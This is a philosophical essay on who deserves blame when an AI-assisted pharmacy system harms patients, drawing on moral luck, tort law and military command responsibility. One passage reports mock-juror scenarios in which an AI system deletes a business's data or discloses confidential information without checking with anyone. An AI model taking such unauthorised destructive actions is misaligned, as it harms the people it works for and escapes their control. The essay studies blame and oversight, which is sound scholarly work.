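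Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This leads to a dilemma, because victims cannot demand answers from everyone, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Assigning oversight duties partly solves the problem. A family has a reason to question the pharmacist first, because her job was to check the order. But if they question only her, the people who designed and bought the system never have to answer, and she faces the pressure in their place, much as the operators did in the cases Elish describes.

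### The unmet wish for a culprit

A family may want more than the explanation and sorrow the pharmacist can offer, but nobody deserves to suffer for the death. Danaher calls this situation a retribution gap, and this is a pure case because nobody was even slightly at fault.

There is some evidence that people blame the AI system itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors assigned fault for harms such as an AI system deleting a business's data or disclosing confidential information. Of 190 participants, 69 (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the system in at least one scenario. One thought the system deserved the most blame because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent of the fault for deleting files, but noted that it could do so only if its deployer's settings allowed it.

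The experiment gives Danaher limited support. Almost two thirds of the participants never assigned the machine any fault. Those who did could also blame its deployer, so the experiment does not show what people want when no human is at fault. Assigning a machine 35 per cent of the fault in a damages claim is also different from wanting someone to suffer.

Suppose, though, that bereaved families do badly want a culprit. Imagine that before the hospital group had the system, its pharmacists let 300 harmful errors reach patients each year, 100 of them through negligence. Now everyone is diligent and 50 errors get through. No one is to blame for those 50, but 250 fewer patients are harmed each year. It would be perverse to regret this change because it leaves fewer people to punish.

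The frustration can still lead to the scapegoating and loss of trust that Danaher warns of. The hospital could reduce this danger by publishing in advance how many errors it expects, so that a death does not look like proof that somebody failed.

Champagne notes that we might also lose the power of blame to deter people from causing harm. But if everyone fulfilled their duties, there was no neglect to deter. Society might still want the software company to look for better precautions than its duties currently require. Strict liability for every error would give the company a reason to do so.

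### Fault in the decision to deploy

The hospital's board may be to blame for the deaths because of its earlier decision to use the system. It knew that about 50 errors a year would reach patients, although nobody foresaw any particular overdose.

A paper on autonomous weapons published by HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, argues that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results from deploying such a weapon if they knew, or should have known, that its outcomes would be unpredictable and could include massive loss of life. It also argues that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share this responsibility.

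Simpson and Müller make a similar point about Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers. They agree that there may be nobody fully responsible for some killings by children, such as the murder of the toddler James Bulger by two ten-year-olds in 1993, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But child soldiers kill because adults armed them and led them into battle, and those adults are responsible for the deaths. Giving children tools that require technical and moral competence is negligent, even when the task itself is permissible.

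Porter (2021) develops this argument in more detail in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. She and her colleagues had thought, in their 2018 paper on safety engineers, that a responsibility gap might remain if everyone's work was exemplary. She later argued that people who deploy an autonomous system delegate decisions to it. They start the task, let the system take a human's place and authorise it to act for them. Porter concludes that they are open to moral appraisal for what it does as if they had done it themselves, even if they could not foresee or control it.

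In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta's self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket when a child runs out from behind parked cars. Because sunlight is flickering through the trees, the sensors detect the child late. The car signals Jacinta to take over but leaves her too little time, and it hits and injures the child. Porter holds that Jacinta, the engineers and the regulators who approved the car all took part in the decision to delegate, so each must justify their part in it.

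So far this resembles Kiener's view, but Porter sets a demanding standard for escaping blame. Besides not being negligent, Jacinta must have had a purpose good enough to justify imposing the risk, and the assessment of that risk must have taken account of values such as fairness to those exposed to it. Porter regards driving to the supermarket as morally neutral. If Jacinta used the car merely because it was convenient, she could be to blame for the child's injury even if she met every standard of care.

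We can test whether such a fault is real by asking whether it existed the day before the accident. People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was, so we should be suspicious of a fault that nobody can find until someone is hurt. Porter's standard passes this test because it concerns the risks people accepted and their reasons for accepting them. But by that standard, everyone who rides to the shops in such a car and arrives without incident has the same fault. If that judgment is too harsh on them, it is also too harsh on Jacinta.

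The standard also seems to condemn people who drive themselves to the supermarket, since they too endanger pedestrians for the sake of convenience. Porter defends this strictness by arguing that delegating to a machine imposes a special risk, because the machine may behave in surprising ways and cause accidents that a human driver would not. But it may also avoid accidents that a human driver would have caused. If Jacinta's car drives more safely than she does, she reduced the danger to the child by using it, and it is hard to see why she should be blamed for that.

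It seems better to compare a decision with its alternatives. The board had an excellent reason to use the system if it expected errors to fall from 300 a year to 50. But suppose pharmacists working alone had let only 20 through, and the board bought the system to save money. In that case, the board knowingly accepted 30 more errors a year, a fault someone could have pointed out before any patient died.

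Porter is also right that it matters who bears the risk. Suppose the total falls from 300 errors to 50, but the number that affect children rises from 10 to 30. The board has made adults safer while exposing children to more errors, and it may be at fault for not looking for a way to avoid this.

Investigators could guard against hindsight by giving independent reviewers the documents the board relied on, without telling them whether anyone had died. They could mix in documents from hospitals where nobody died. If the reviewers see nothing wrong with the board's decision until they learn about a death, there was probably nothing wrong with it.

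Looking at the decision to deploy therefore reveals some faults that we would miss if we looked only at the pharmacist. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the blame for these faults indirect. But the decision to deploy cannot make someone blameworthy for every death unless it is always wrong to use a machine that sometimes makes fatal errors. Porter thinks that purposes such as diagnosing illness can justify the risk, and that people who deploy a system responsibly for such a purpose deserve sympathy, not anger, if it does harm. She thinks others can still demand a justification from them, so her view of these cases is close to Kiener's.

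### Accepting blame in advance

If nobody is to blame for a death, someone might still volunteer to take the blame. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They called this "blank check" responsibility and extended it to all robots in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (2023).

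Champagne and Tonkens ask the reader to imagine a robot that goes on a killing spree. If a mob blames you although you had nothing to do with the robot, it is treating you unjustly. But if you switched the robot on after publicly promising to answer for anything it did, the mob's wish to blame you seems far more justified. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish accepting blame in advance from scapegoating, where others impose it after the harm, and from martyrdom, where someone volunteers for it after the harm. They also expect such promises to deter people from activating dangerous robots.

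Champagne and Tonkens quote Kiener, who objects that nobody can fittingly blame a faultless person and that "a mere declaration" does not change this. They reply that the person is indirectly at fault and has consented to be, and that the robot could not have done anything if she had not vouched for it.

But people can make a harm possible without being at fault for it, as the electricians who wired the hospital did with the overdoses. If the person was wrong to switch the robot on, she is to blame whether or not she promised to accept blame. If she was right to switch it on, the promise alone has to put her at fault.

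It is hard to see how a promise to accept blame could make someone deserve punishment. Suppose a mother offers to go to prison in place of her son, and the court lets her. She has consented to the punishment, but she does not deserve it. Or suppose two chief pharmacists approve the same system on the same good evidence, and five patients die at each of their hospitals. One had signed a promise to accept the blame, and the other had refused. If promises created desert, only the first would deserve punishment, which a retributivist cannot accept because both made the same decision for the same reasons.

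But the promise can create obligations. The chief pharmacist who signed it owes the families an explanation, and she could also have promised to resign or pay compensation. Her promise would help when there are too many people to hold answerable, because the families could begin with her without singling her out unjustly. Kiener now understands taking responsibility in roughly this way. He thinks someone who volunteers is already answerable and gives others permission to hold her to it.

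Even these obligations depend on a free choice. Champagne and Tonkens stress that nobody has to accept the risk, since a person can always decide not to activate the robot. A chief pharmacist who would lose her job for refusing to sign has much less freedom.

Asking an overseer to sign for a system may still be useful if it makes her look at the evidence first. If she vouches for the system without reading test results that show it overdosing children, she is at fault before any child is harmed. She would then be to blame for the deaths she would have prevented by reading the results, even if the document she signed did not mention blame.

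## Whether worse outcomes make a lapse more blameworthy

Emma and Frank, pharmacists on the same evening shift, each approve one order without opening it so they can leave a few minutes early. Emma's order contains ten times the right dose, and the patient dies. Frank's order is correct, and his patient goes home. The software had assigned the orders at random, so Frank could just as easily have received the lethal one.

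Emma and Frank had the same duty and breached it in the same way for the same reason. Emma is to blame for a death, because a proper check would have prevented it and her duty was to guard against deaths of this kind. Frank has no death to be blamed for. But it is less clear that Emma deserves more blame than Frank. If she doesn't, she deserves only as much as anyone deserves for skipping one check, which seems far too little for a death. (The regress argument would excuse many lapses altogether, but suppose that this one deserves some blame.)

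### Outcome luck

The difference between Emma and Frank is outcome luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Luck* defines as luck in the way things turn out. Philosophers speak of moral luck when something outside a person's control affects how much praise or blame she deserves. The current debate began with papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel, both called *Moral Luck*.

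Williams described a feeling he called agent-regret, using the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener explains it as sorrow and the wish that one's own actions had not contributed to what happened. A passer-by may be just as sad about the child, but only the driver can feel agent-regret.

Nagel changed the example so that the driver was slightly at fault. *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (Keating, 2006) quotes this version, in which the driver has not had his brakes checked recently and his negligence contributes to the child's death. He will blame himself for the death. If no child had run into the road, he would have been just as negligent but would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes.

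Nagel also imagines someone who remembers that she left a baby in the bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned, she has done something awful, and if it has not, she has merely been careless. Her carelessness is already in the past, and only the result is unknown to her.

These examples are puzzling because most people also believe that a person's blameworthiness cannot depend on what she does not control. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* points out that ordinary thinking implies both that two such drivers are equally blameworthy and that they are not. Nagel thought this conflict was real, not the result of a simple error.

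He also identified three other kinds of luck. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces, constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person she is, and causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what she does. Suppose a third pharmacist, Grace, would have skipped the same check but was on holiday that evening. She avoided a lapse through circumstantial luck, whereas Frank committed one that happened to cause no harm.

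### If only the lapse counts

One answer is that Emma and Frank deserve the same blame. Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, and one can likewise say that bad or careless conduct is equally blameworthy whatever its results. Enoch and Marmor defend this answer in *The Case Against Moral Luck*. They think the requirement of control is so plausible that only very strong reasons could justify giving it up, and that believers in moral luck have not supplied such reasons.

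They still have to explain why most people would react very differently to Emma and Frank. This may be partly because a bad outcome is evidence of fault. In the earlier example, pharmacists skip the check on 2 per cent of orders, and 20 of the 69 harmful orders that reach patients each year are unchecked. If we know only that a pharmacist approved an order, the chance that she skipped the check is 2 per cent. It rises to 29 per cent if we learn that the order was harmful and reached the patient. It is therefore reasonable to be more suspicious of her after a death. But once we know from the hospital's records that she never opened the order, the death is no further evidence of what she did.

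An outcome can also change what a person should do without changing how much blame she deserves. Emma, unlike Frank, has a bereaved family to face. She may owe them an apology and an explanation, and we may mistake these extra obligations for extra guilt.

Zimmerman offers another explanation by separating what a person is to blame for from how much blame she deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who attempt murder, only one of whom succeeds. The one who succeeds is responsible for a death, but both can be equally blameworthy. Likewise, Emma is to blame for skipping a check and for a death, while Frank is to blame only for skipping a check, but she does not deserve more blame than he does.

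If Zimmerman is right, someone who breaches an oversight duty can be to blame for a harm without deserving blame in proportion to it. The family can truthfully say that Emma is to blame for the death, but not that she deserves a heavier punishment than Frank, who may deserve no more than a warning.

His view has an awkward consequence, which he accepts. If luck cannot affect how much blame people deserve, neither can luck in their circumstances. Grace would have skipped the check if she had been at work, so she is as blameworthy as Emma, even though there is nothing she is to blame for. Many people who accept that Emma and Frank are equally blameworthy will find this hard to believe.

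Even if blame depends only on the lapse, an overseer can still deserve substantial blame, because some lapses are much worse than others. In the pharmacy example, one order in 10,000 is dangerous, a check would catch 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, and one in ten of those would kill. Skipping one check therefore has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a death. A pharmacist who skips 1,000 checks in a year has roughly a 1 per cent chance of killing someone.

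Suppose this pharmacist, Henry, is lucky and harms nobody. If only the lapses count, he deserves much more blame than Emma, although the family and the newspapers have never heard of him. A hospital that accepted this view would check its records for people like Henry instead of waiting for deaths. But nobody would deserve blame in proportion to the death of Emma's patient.

### If the outcome counts

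Hartman, by contrast, argues that luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy a person is. One of his arguments is that most people already accept this for circumstances, since they think someone who actually does wrong is more blameworthy than someone who merely would have done it in another situation. He sees no good reason to treat luck in results differently.

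This makes it harder to say that Emma and Frank are equally blameworthy but Grace is less so. Grace had no more control over being on holiday than Frank had over whether his order was safe. The obvious reply is that Frank did something wrong and Grace did not, whereas Emma and Frank did the same thing. But that reply works only if blame depends on what people did and not on what they controlled.

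Defenders of Enoch and Marmor can accept that Grace is as bad as the others, or they can say that we blame people for things they did, so there must be an act before the question of control arises. The second response seems more attractive, but it gives up the simple principle that nothing outside a person's control can affect her blameworthiness.

If outcomes count, Emma deserves more blame than Frank, and assigning duties does more to close the retribution gap. Nagel describes negligence as making people responsible for what fate contributes, as long as they contributed something themselves. Emma's contribution would be her breach of duty, so the death could add to her blame.

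Emma's punishment would then depend partly on a random assignment of orders. That is hard to reconcile with retributivism unless one believes, as Hartman does, that chance can change what people deserve. Someone who disagrees will think that she is being punished for her bad luck.

It is also doubtful that the outcome could add enough blame to match the gravity of a death. If blame rose in full proportion to harm, Emma would be about as blameworthy as a pharmacist who deliberately poisoned a patient, since each caused one death. Almost nobody believes this, so the kind of fault must limit how much an outcome can add. Hartman claims only that luck partly determines blame. Even if he is right, Emma's blame may fall well short of the gravity of the death.

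The problem is more pronounced when one decision affects many patients. Suppose two chief pharmacists each approve a software update without reading the test report. One update contains an error that kills 50 people, and the other works perfectly. The difference in deaths is due to luck. But both pharmacists knew their update would apply to thousands of patients, and both were at fault for taking a risk on that scale. So both deserve more blame than Emma, even if outcomes don't affect blame.

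Luck can also affect the oversight of AI agents in a different way. Baum and colleagues argue that when an overseer writes an agent's instructions in advance, her luck lies in whether they happened to cover the considerations that later mattered, and no longer mainly in whether the agent acts well on a particular occasion. They worry that people will mistake bad luck for fault by concluding that her instructions were inadequate because they did not cover a case.

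Baum and colleagues solve this by asking whether she could reasonably have anticipated the case. If not, she has an excuse. This protects an overseer who was not at fault, but it does not tell us how to compare two who were. If two chief pharmacists both forget to mention kidney failure, and only one has a patient with it that month, Baum and colleagues can say that both were negligent, but this does not answer the original question about Emma and Frank.

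### What the unlucky person should take on

The philosopher Susan Wolf tries to accommodate both views in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001). She agrees that equally faulty people deserve equal blame from others. But she thinks something would be wrong with a driver who killed someone and felt no worse than an equally faulty driver who, by luck, did not. Kiener reports that she calls it "appalling" for a driver to dismiss the death he caused as having nothing to do with him.

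Wolf explains this by describing a virtue that has no ordinary name. A person with this virtue accepts that her actions have effects beyond her control and takes responsibility for those effects. Wolf compares the virtue to generosity, because she takes on more responsibility than others have a right to assign her, just as a generous person gives more than others have a right to demand.

On this view, Emma should not tell herself that she did only what Frank did. She might write to the family, attend the inquest and spend years training others to avoid her mistake. It would be bizarre for Frank to do all this for a patient who came to no harm. But the family would be wrong to tell Emma that she deserves a harsher punishment than Frank.

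Wolf explains the different feelings we expect from Emma and Frank without making what they deserve depend on chance. On her view, the family can also receive something more personal than compensation. But this cannot close a retribution gap, because what Emma takes on is hers to offer, and Wolf says others may not demand it. The hospital would be making such a demand if it forced her to display remorse in proportion to the harm.

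Relying on the virtue of taking responsibility may also be unwise. A conscientious overseer may blame herself severely for a death that her managers could have prevented by giving her more time, while the managers blame themselves very little. In such cases, how much responsibility people take on is a poor guide to how much they deserve.

### Momentary carelessness and massive loss

The same mismatch between fault and harm arises when courts award damages. Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995) begins with two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Nothing happens to Fortune. Fate fails to see that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist, Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, a modest sum for his injuries but enough to bankrupt Fate.

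The lapse they share is very common. Keating cites a 1970 study by the US Department of Transportation, which found that even a "good" driver in Washington, D.C., one with no accident in five years, made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving. In *Negligent Wrongs*, a later draft, Keating calls the moral culpability of such lapses slight. He thinks Fortune's case shows this, since people hardly blame anyone for a moment's inattention that causes no harm.

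Waldron objects that it is unfair for one of two equally careless people, Fate and Fortune, to lose everything while the other loses nothing. *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007) lists other ways luck affects damages. A driver may be less skilled than average through no fault of his own, or may hit someone with an unusually fragile skull and owe far more than if he had hit anyone else.

Some legal theorists reply that Fate and Fortune acted differently, because only Fate injured Hurt. Ernest Weinrib holds that the law of damages rests on the relation between the person who does a harm and the person who suffers it. Keating answers that Fate and Fortune imposed the same risk, and that imposing a risk is like buying a lottery ticket. Buying a ticket is necessary for winning, but nobody thinks that buying and winning are a single act.

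Keating proposes spreading the cost of accidents among everyone who creates the same kind of risk. In the pharmacy example, staff skip about 200,000 checks a year and so cause about two deaths. If each family is owed €5 million, charging €50 for every skipped check would raise the money. Emma and Frank would each pay €50, the families would receive the full amount, and nobody would go bankrupt.

Arthur Ripstein argues against Waldron that if chance is an arbitrary reason for making Fate pay, it is also arbitrary to compensate only people whose misfortune came from someone's carelessness. Someone whose back is broken by a falling tree needs the money just as much. Keating replies that people have reason to resent mistreatment by others but not natural misfortune, so a society can treat the two differently without contradiction.

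Waldron's argument carries over to blame only in part. His point that it is unfair to make damages depend on luck applies here with even more force. A court that makes Fate pay $5 million can at least say that Hurt has suffered a loss of that size and that somebody has to bear it. Waldron notes that compensating victims is central to the law of damages but at best secondary in criminal law. Hurt needs money for his care, but nobody has a comparable need for Emma to suffer.

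The remedy does not work for punishment, because 100,000 mild reprimands do not add up to one severe punishment the way 100,000 payments of €50 add up to €5 million. A hospital could treat careless pharmacists fairly by reprimanding Emma and Frank equally, but the family would then see only a reprimand follow the death.

Waldron also considers whether one could defend the unequal burden as a fair lottery, an idea the philosopher David Lewis had applied to criminal punishment. Lewis observed that the law punishes successful murder attempts more severely than failed ones. He suggested that this amounts to a lottery in which everyone who takes the same risk with a victim's life runs the same risk of a heavy sentence. On this view, Emma and Frank would each have taken a 1 in 100,000 chance of severe punishment, and Emma happened to lose the lottery.

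This might make it fair to punish them differently, since they faced the same odds. It would not show that Emma is more blameworthy, any more than drawing the short straw shows that someone deserved it. A retributivist who thinks that a lapse like hers deserves only a warning will also object to a lottery that could send her to prison, even if the lottery is fair.

### Small faults and large teams

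Danaher worries that a robot's makers will deserve too little blame relative to the gravity of the harm, and this worry does not depend on luck. He adds that large teams build sophisticated robots and that no single member controls the result. He thinks that, at best, a small amount of blame will be spread over many people.

This combines the claim that each person's fault is slight to begin with and the separate claim that the number of people involved reduces each person's blame further.

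Baum and colleagues reject the second claim, at least for answerability, because responsibility "is not a pie" to be divided. Blame often works the same way. If several people agree to poison a patient and carry out the plan together, the number of people involved doesn't reduce the punishment each deserves for the murder.

Dividing up work can reduce how much each person is at fault. Suppose 50 engineers are each assigned one fiftieth of the drugs in the pharmacy system to test. One of them skips her share, and a patient dies because of an error in a drug she should have tested. The other 49 did their work, so she cannot reduce her blame for this death by pointing to them. But she left only 2 per cent of the drugs untested, so she created a much smaller risk than a single engineer would have created by testing nothing.

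Danaher is right that large teams can leave each member with only a small fault, but not because the members share a fixed amount of blame. If ten people contribute to one death through minor lapses, and each deserves a warning, a retributivist can issue ten warnings but cannot combine them into a prison sentence for one person, because none of the ten deserves prison.

Assigning a named pharmacist the duty to stop dangerous orders means she cannot say that her part was too small to matter, even if hundreds of engineers built the system. But her lapse may still be slight. If her fault was to skip one check, it is equally serious whether she worked alone or with a thousand others.

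Blame may match harm more closely for people who oversee many decisions. Keating observes that in large organised activities, luck determines who causes an injury but not whether injuries occur. Suppose a manager learns that staff skip 200,000 checks a year and decides to do nothing, although she could easily stop them. She should expect about two deaths a year. The chance that nobody dies is about one in seven in one year, but less than one in 10,000 over five years.

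Emma can say with some justification that the death was terrible luck, but the manager can't say this about the ten or so deaths she should have expected over five years. The manager can therefore deserve severe blame even if there is no moral luck and only the risk she accepted counts, provided she knew about the skipped checks and had no good reason to tolerate them.

### How people assign blame

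Experiments can show whether people actually blame unlucky agents more, and sometimes why. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and Punishment*, gave people short stories in which he separately varied what a person wanted, what she believed would happen and what did happen. In one story, a sculpture student welds metal that her partner is holding, and the partner is burned in some versions but not in others. People judged how wrong the act was mainly by the person's mental state, especially her beliefs. Their judgements of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had caused harm.

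This fits how people respond to Emma and Frank. They may say that both acted equally wrongly and still want to punish Emma more. But it does not show that they would defend the difference if someone pointed it out.

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No Luck for Moral Luck*, tested whether people judge an agent more harshly when the outcome is worse. When separate groups each read about only one agent, the group that read about the harmful outcome judged more harshly. When the same people compared a lucky and an unlucky agent, the vast majority judged them equally wrong and equally blameworthy. If considered judgements are better evidence than first reactions, this result supports Enoch and Marmor against Hartman. It also suggests that the puzzle Nagel described is less deeply rooted in ordinary thinking than he supposed.

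Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants to investigate why people who see only one case judge an agent more harshly when bad luck leads to harm. Participants who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable all along than those who learned of a neutral one, and therefore judged the agent more negligent and more culpable. Kneer and Skoczeń argue that this is hindsight bias, a systematic error about probability. Some of the methods they tried for reducing it were promising.

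The members of an inquiry into Emma's lapse could easily make the same error. The true chance that her order was dangerous was 1 in 10,000. If they know that the patient died and estimate the chance at 1 in 100, they will think she took a risk a hundred times greater than she did. They may believe they are blaming her only for her lapse, even though the outcome has distorted their view of it. Telling them the system's measured error rate before they hear about the death might help.

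These experiments concern ordinary agents, but researchers have also studied how people divide blame between humans and machines. Danaher describes a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous but blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. In another study, people held robots less responsible the less human they looked. Danaher points out that neither a machine's appearance nor its explanations should affect who deserves blame.

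Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied a situation closer to an overseer's. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car with two drivers, each a human or a machine, one of whom could correct the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

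When someone dies because an overseer failed to catch an AI system's error, the case usually has this second form, because both the machine and the human made mistakes. The result suggests that the public will focus on Emma and pay too little attention to the system that proposed the dose. It gives some experimental support to Elish's argument about moral crumple zones.

The AI system's recommendation also affects blame. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had detected it, compared with 50 per cent if the system had missed it too. Giving jurors the system's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist.

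Some of this difference may be reasonable, because someone who ignores a correct warning had a better chance to avoid the mistake. Emma had no warning because the system had cleared the order, so jurors might be gentler with her than with a pharmacist who had overridden an alert. But the patient was harmed in every version of the radiologist's case, and the pedestrian died in every version of the car accident, so neither study shows how much more people would blame Emma than Frank.

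## How law grades failures of supervision

Courts punished bad supervisors long before anyone supervised AI systems, so they have had to decide what a supervisor must have done wrong to be punished, and whether a graver harm calls for a heavier penalty. Their answers show which principles lawmakers and judges have been willing to apply to real people. They don't prove what anyone deserves, because lawmakers also aim to deter and laws can be unjust.

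Military law has the longest record of grading failures of supervision, because commanders often have to answer for acts that others carried out. Lawyers call this command responsibility.

### What a commander must have known

Near the end of the Second World War, Japanese troops under General Tomoyuki Yamashita committed atrocities in the Philippines. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court let the conviction stand. Danaher notes that the verdict was controversial because communications had broken down and Yamashita was allegedly unaware of what his troops had done.

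The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, reviewed this history in its 2005 judgment on Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian army commander. It found that Justice Murphy, who dissented in Yamashita's case, objected mainly that nobody had shown the general knew about the crimes. Murphy accepted that a commander could be guilty if he knew his troops were about to commit a crime and had the power to stop them, but he would not convict a man merely for losing control of a disorganised army under attack.

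Other courts that tried commanders after the war set different standards. In the High Command case, an American tribunal trying German generals required personal neglect amounting to a "wanton, immoral disregard" of what subordinates were doing, which is close to recklessness. In the case of the Japanese admiral Toyoda, it was enough that a commander should have learned of the atrocities "by the exercise of ordinary diligence", which is a standard of ordinary negligence.

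The ICTY settled on a test between these two. The prosecution had to prove three things:

1. The accused had effective control over the people who committed the crime, meaning that he was actually able to prevent or punish it.
2. He knew, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit it or had done so.
3. He failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or to punish them.

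A commander had reason to know if he had information that put him on notice, even if it did not describe a particular crime. Knowing that some of his soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, could be enough. If such information made further inquiry necessary, he could not excuse himself by saying he was not certain. But he was not liable for failing to gather information unless he had the means to get it and deliberately refrained. The tribunal's appeal judges also ruled out criminal negligence as a basis for conviction.

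A hospital manager who had a report showing that her pharmacists miss many overdoses would meet this test if she did nothing, even if she never drew the obvious conclusion from the report. The tribunal treated failing to draw such a conclusion as equivalent to knowledge, but a person who has not drawn it is not consciously taking a risk. Zimmerman and Rosen might excuse her, while Clarke could blame her because her ignorance was substandard. A manager who had never thought of measuring the pharmacists' performance would not be convicted.

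The permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) uses a broader test for military commanders than the ICTY did. Under Article 28 of the ICC's founding statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior must have known about them or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. It is unclear how much broader the "should have known" test is. The ICC's appeal judges asked lawyers about this in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba but decided it on other grounds.

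If lawmakers extended these rules to AI, the civilian standard would apply to most overseers and their managers. It would hold a manager liable for ignoring clear warnings, but not a pharmacist for missing a figure. Alexander and Ferzan would draw the line in roughly the same place.

### What Bemba should have done

Bemba led a political party in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and commanded its army. In October 2002 he sent troops to the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. In 2016, ICC trial judges convicted him of these crimes under Article 28. He was serving an 18-year sentence when appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo acquitted by ICC Appeals Chamber*.

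The trial judges accepted that Bemba had responded to reports of crimes by setting up inquiries, speaking to his troops, holding a court-martial and writing to a United Nations representative. But they thought these measures were inadequate and meant mainly to protect his army's image.

In *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), a majority of the International Criminal Court's appeal judges reversed Bemba's conviction. They reasoned that a commander must take the measures necessary and reasonable in the circumstances, not every conceivable measure. He may weigh costs and benefits, and may choose the least disruptive measure if he can reasonably expect it to work. The majority warned against judging a commander in hindsight by comparing a list of crimes with a list of things he might have done. Trial judges must instead identify the specific measures that a reasonably diligent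 commander would have taken in his position.

The majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country. It also found that the trial judges had failed to address his claim that he had asked that country's prime minister for an international inquiry. Finally, it faulted them for treating his wish to protect his army's reputation as a sign that his measures were not genuine, since a measure can both protect a reputation and prevent crimes.

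The trial judges had also blamed Bemba for the shortcomings of the inquiries he set up. The majority held that an inquiry's failings count against a commander only if they were serious and correctable, and he knew about them and had the authority to correct them. The same test would suit a hospital manager who orders an audit of the pharmacists' checks. She is not at fault just because the auditors did a poor job, but she may be if she read their report, saw that it left out the night shift and accepted it anyway.

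The majority also thought the trial judges had convicted Bemba of a limited number of crimes but judged his response against a much larger number. This mattered because measures too weak to stop 500 crimes may be enough to stop 20. The majority criticised the judges as well for relying on a measure that the charges had not mentioned, moving his troops away from civilians. Bemba therefore had no proper chance to argue that this was too dangerous.

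The court divided three to two, with Judges Monageng and Hofmański writing in dissent that they would have confirmed the conviction (International Criminal Court, 2018). A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the ruling lightens the burden on commanders and weakens the basis of command responsibility.

The majority's standard seems right for overseers, whether or not the majority applied it correctly to Bemba. It prevents courts from inferring a breach from the harm, which Htin fears they will do. But it makes it hard to convict a supervisor who took many measures, none of which worked well, and that is another reason to specify an overseer's steps in advance.

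### The crime or the dereliction

Suppose a commander knows that his soldiers are about to kill prisoners and does nothing. Lawyers disagree about whether he is guilty of the killings or only of neglecting his duty. The answer affects which crime he is convicted of and how long he spends in prison.

After the war, Canada, France and Britain treated such a commander as an accomplice, reasoning that his failure to act encouraged or assisted the crime. The tribunal in Toyoda's case instead described the offence as a failure to perform his duty as a commander. The ICTY's judgments usually held commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, with little explanation of what that meant.

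In the Halilović judgment, the ICTY trial judges considered a commander responsible for his own omission. They interpreted "for the acts of his subordinates" to mean that he bears responsibility for his failure because of those acts, not that he shares the soldiers' guilt. They still thought the crimes mattered to his punishment, writing that his responsibility is "considered in proportion to the gravity of the offences committed". They acquitted Halilović because the prosecution had not proved that he had effective control over the troops, so they never had to apply this principle in sentencing.

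The judges also held that the prosecution need not prove that the commander's failure caused the crimes, partly because commanders must punish crimes as well as prevent them, and a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it. Article 28 of the ICC's statute, by contrast, requires that the crimes resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. According to the Case Matrix Network's digest of the case law, a commander cannot make up for failing to prevent a crime by punishing the soldiers afterwards.

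Under the Halilović formula, a commander's sentence depends partly on outcome luck, though less than it seems to. If two commanders neglect their troops equally and only one commander's troops kill anyone, only he can be punished, and his sentence depends on what they did. But a commander who knows that his soldiers plan to murder prisoners tolerates something much worse than one who knows that they plan to steal furniture, so the gravity of the crime also measures how badly he behaved. This reasoning does not apply to a pharmacist who doesn't know that an order is dangerous, because the patient's death doesn't make what she was willing to tolerate any worse.

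Commanders convicted of crimes their subordinates committed have received much shorter sentences than murderers usually do. IWPR's *Command Responsibility Convictions* describes the trial of two Bosnian army commanders, Enver Hadžihasanović and Amir Kubura, the first people the tribunal convicted solely for their subordinates' crimes. Hadžihasanović received five years for murder and cruel treatment, and Kubura two and a half years for plunder. In 2008, appeal judges reduced the sentences to three and a half years and two years.

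Germany makes the crime and the dereliction of duty separate offences, so it does not have to choose between them. Under section 4 of the *Code of Crimes against International Law* (Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, 2002), a superior who fails to prevent a subordinate's crime receives the same punishment as the subordinate. For killing a civilian or other protected person in an armed conflict, that punishment is life imprisonment. German courts can normally give a lighter sentence to someone who let a result happen than to someone who caused it, but section 4 rules this out.

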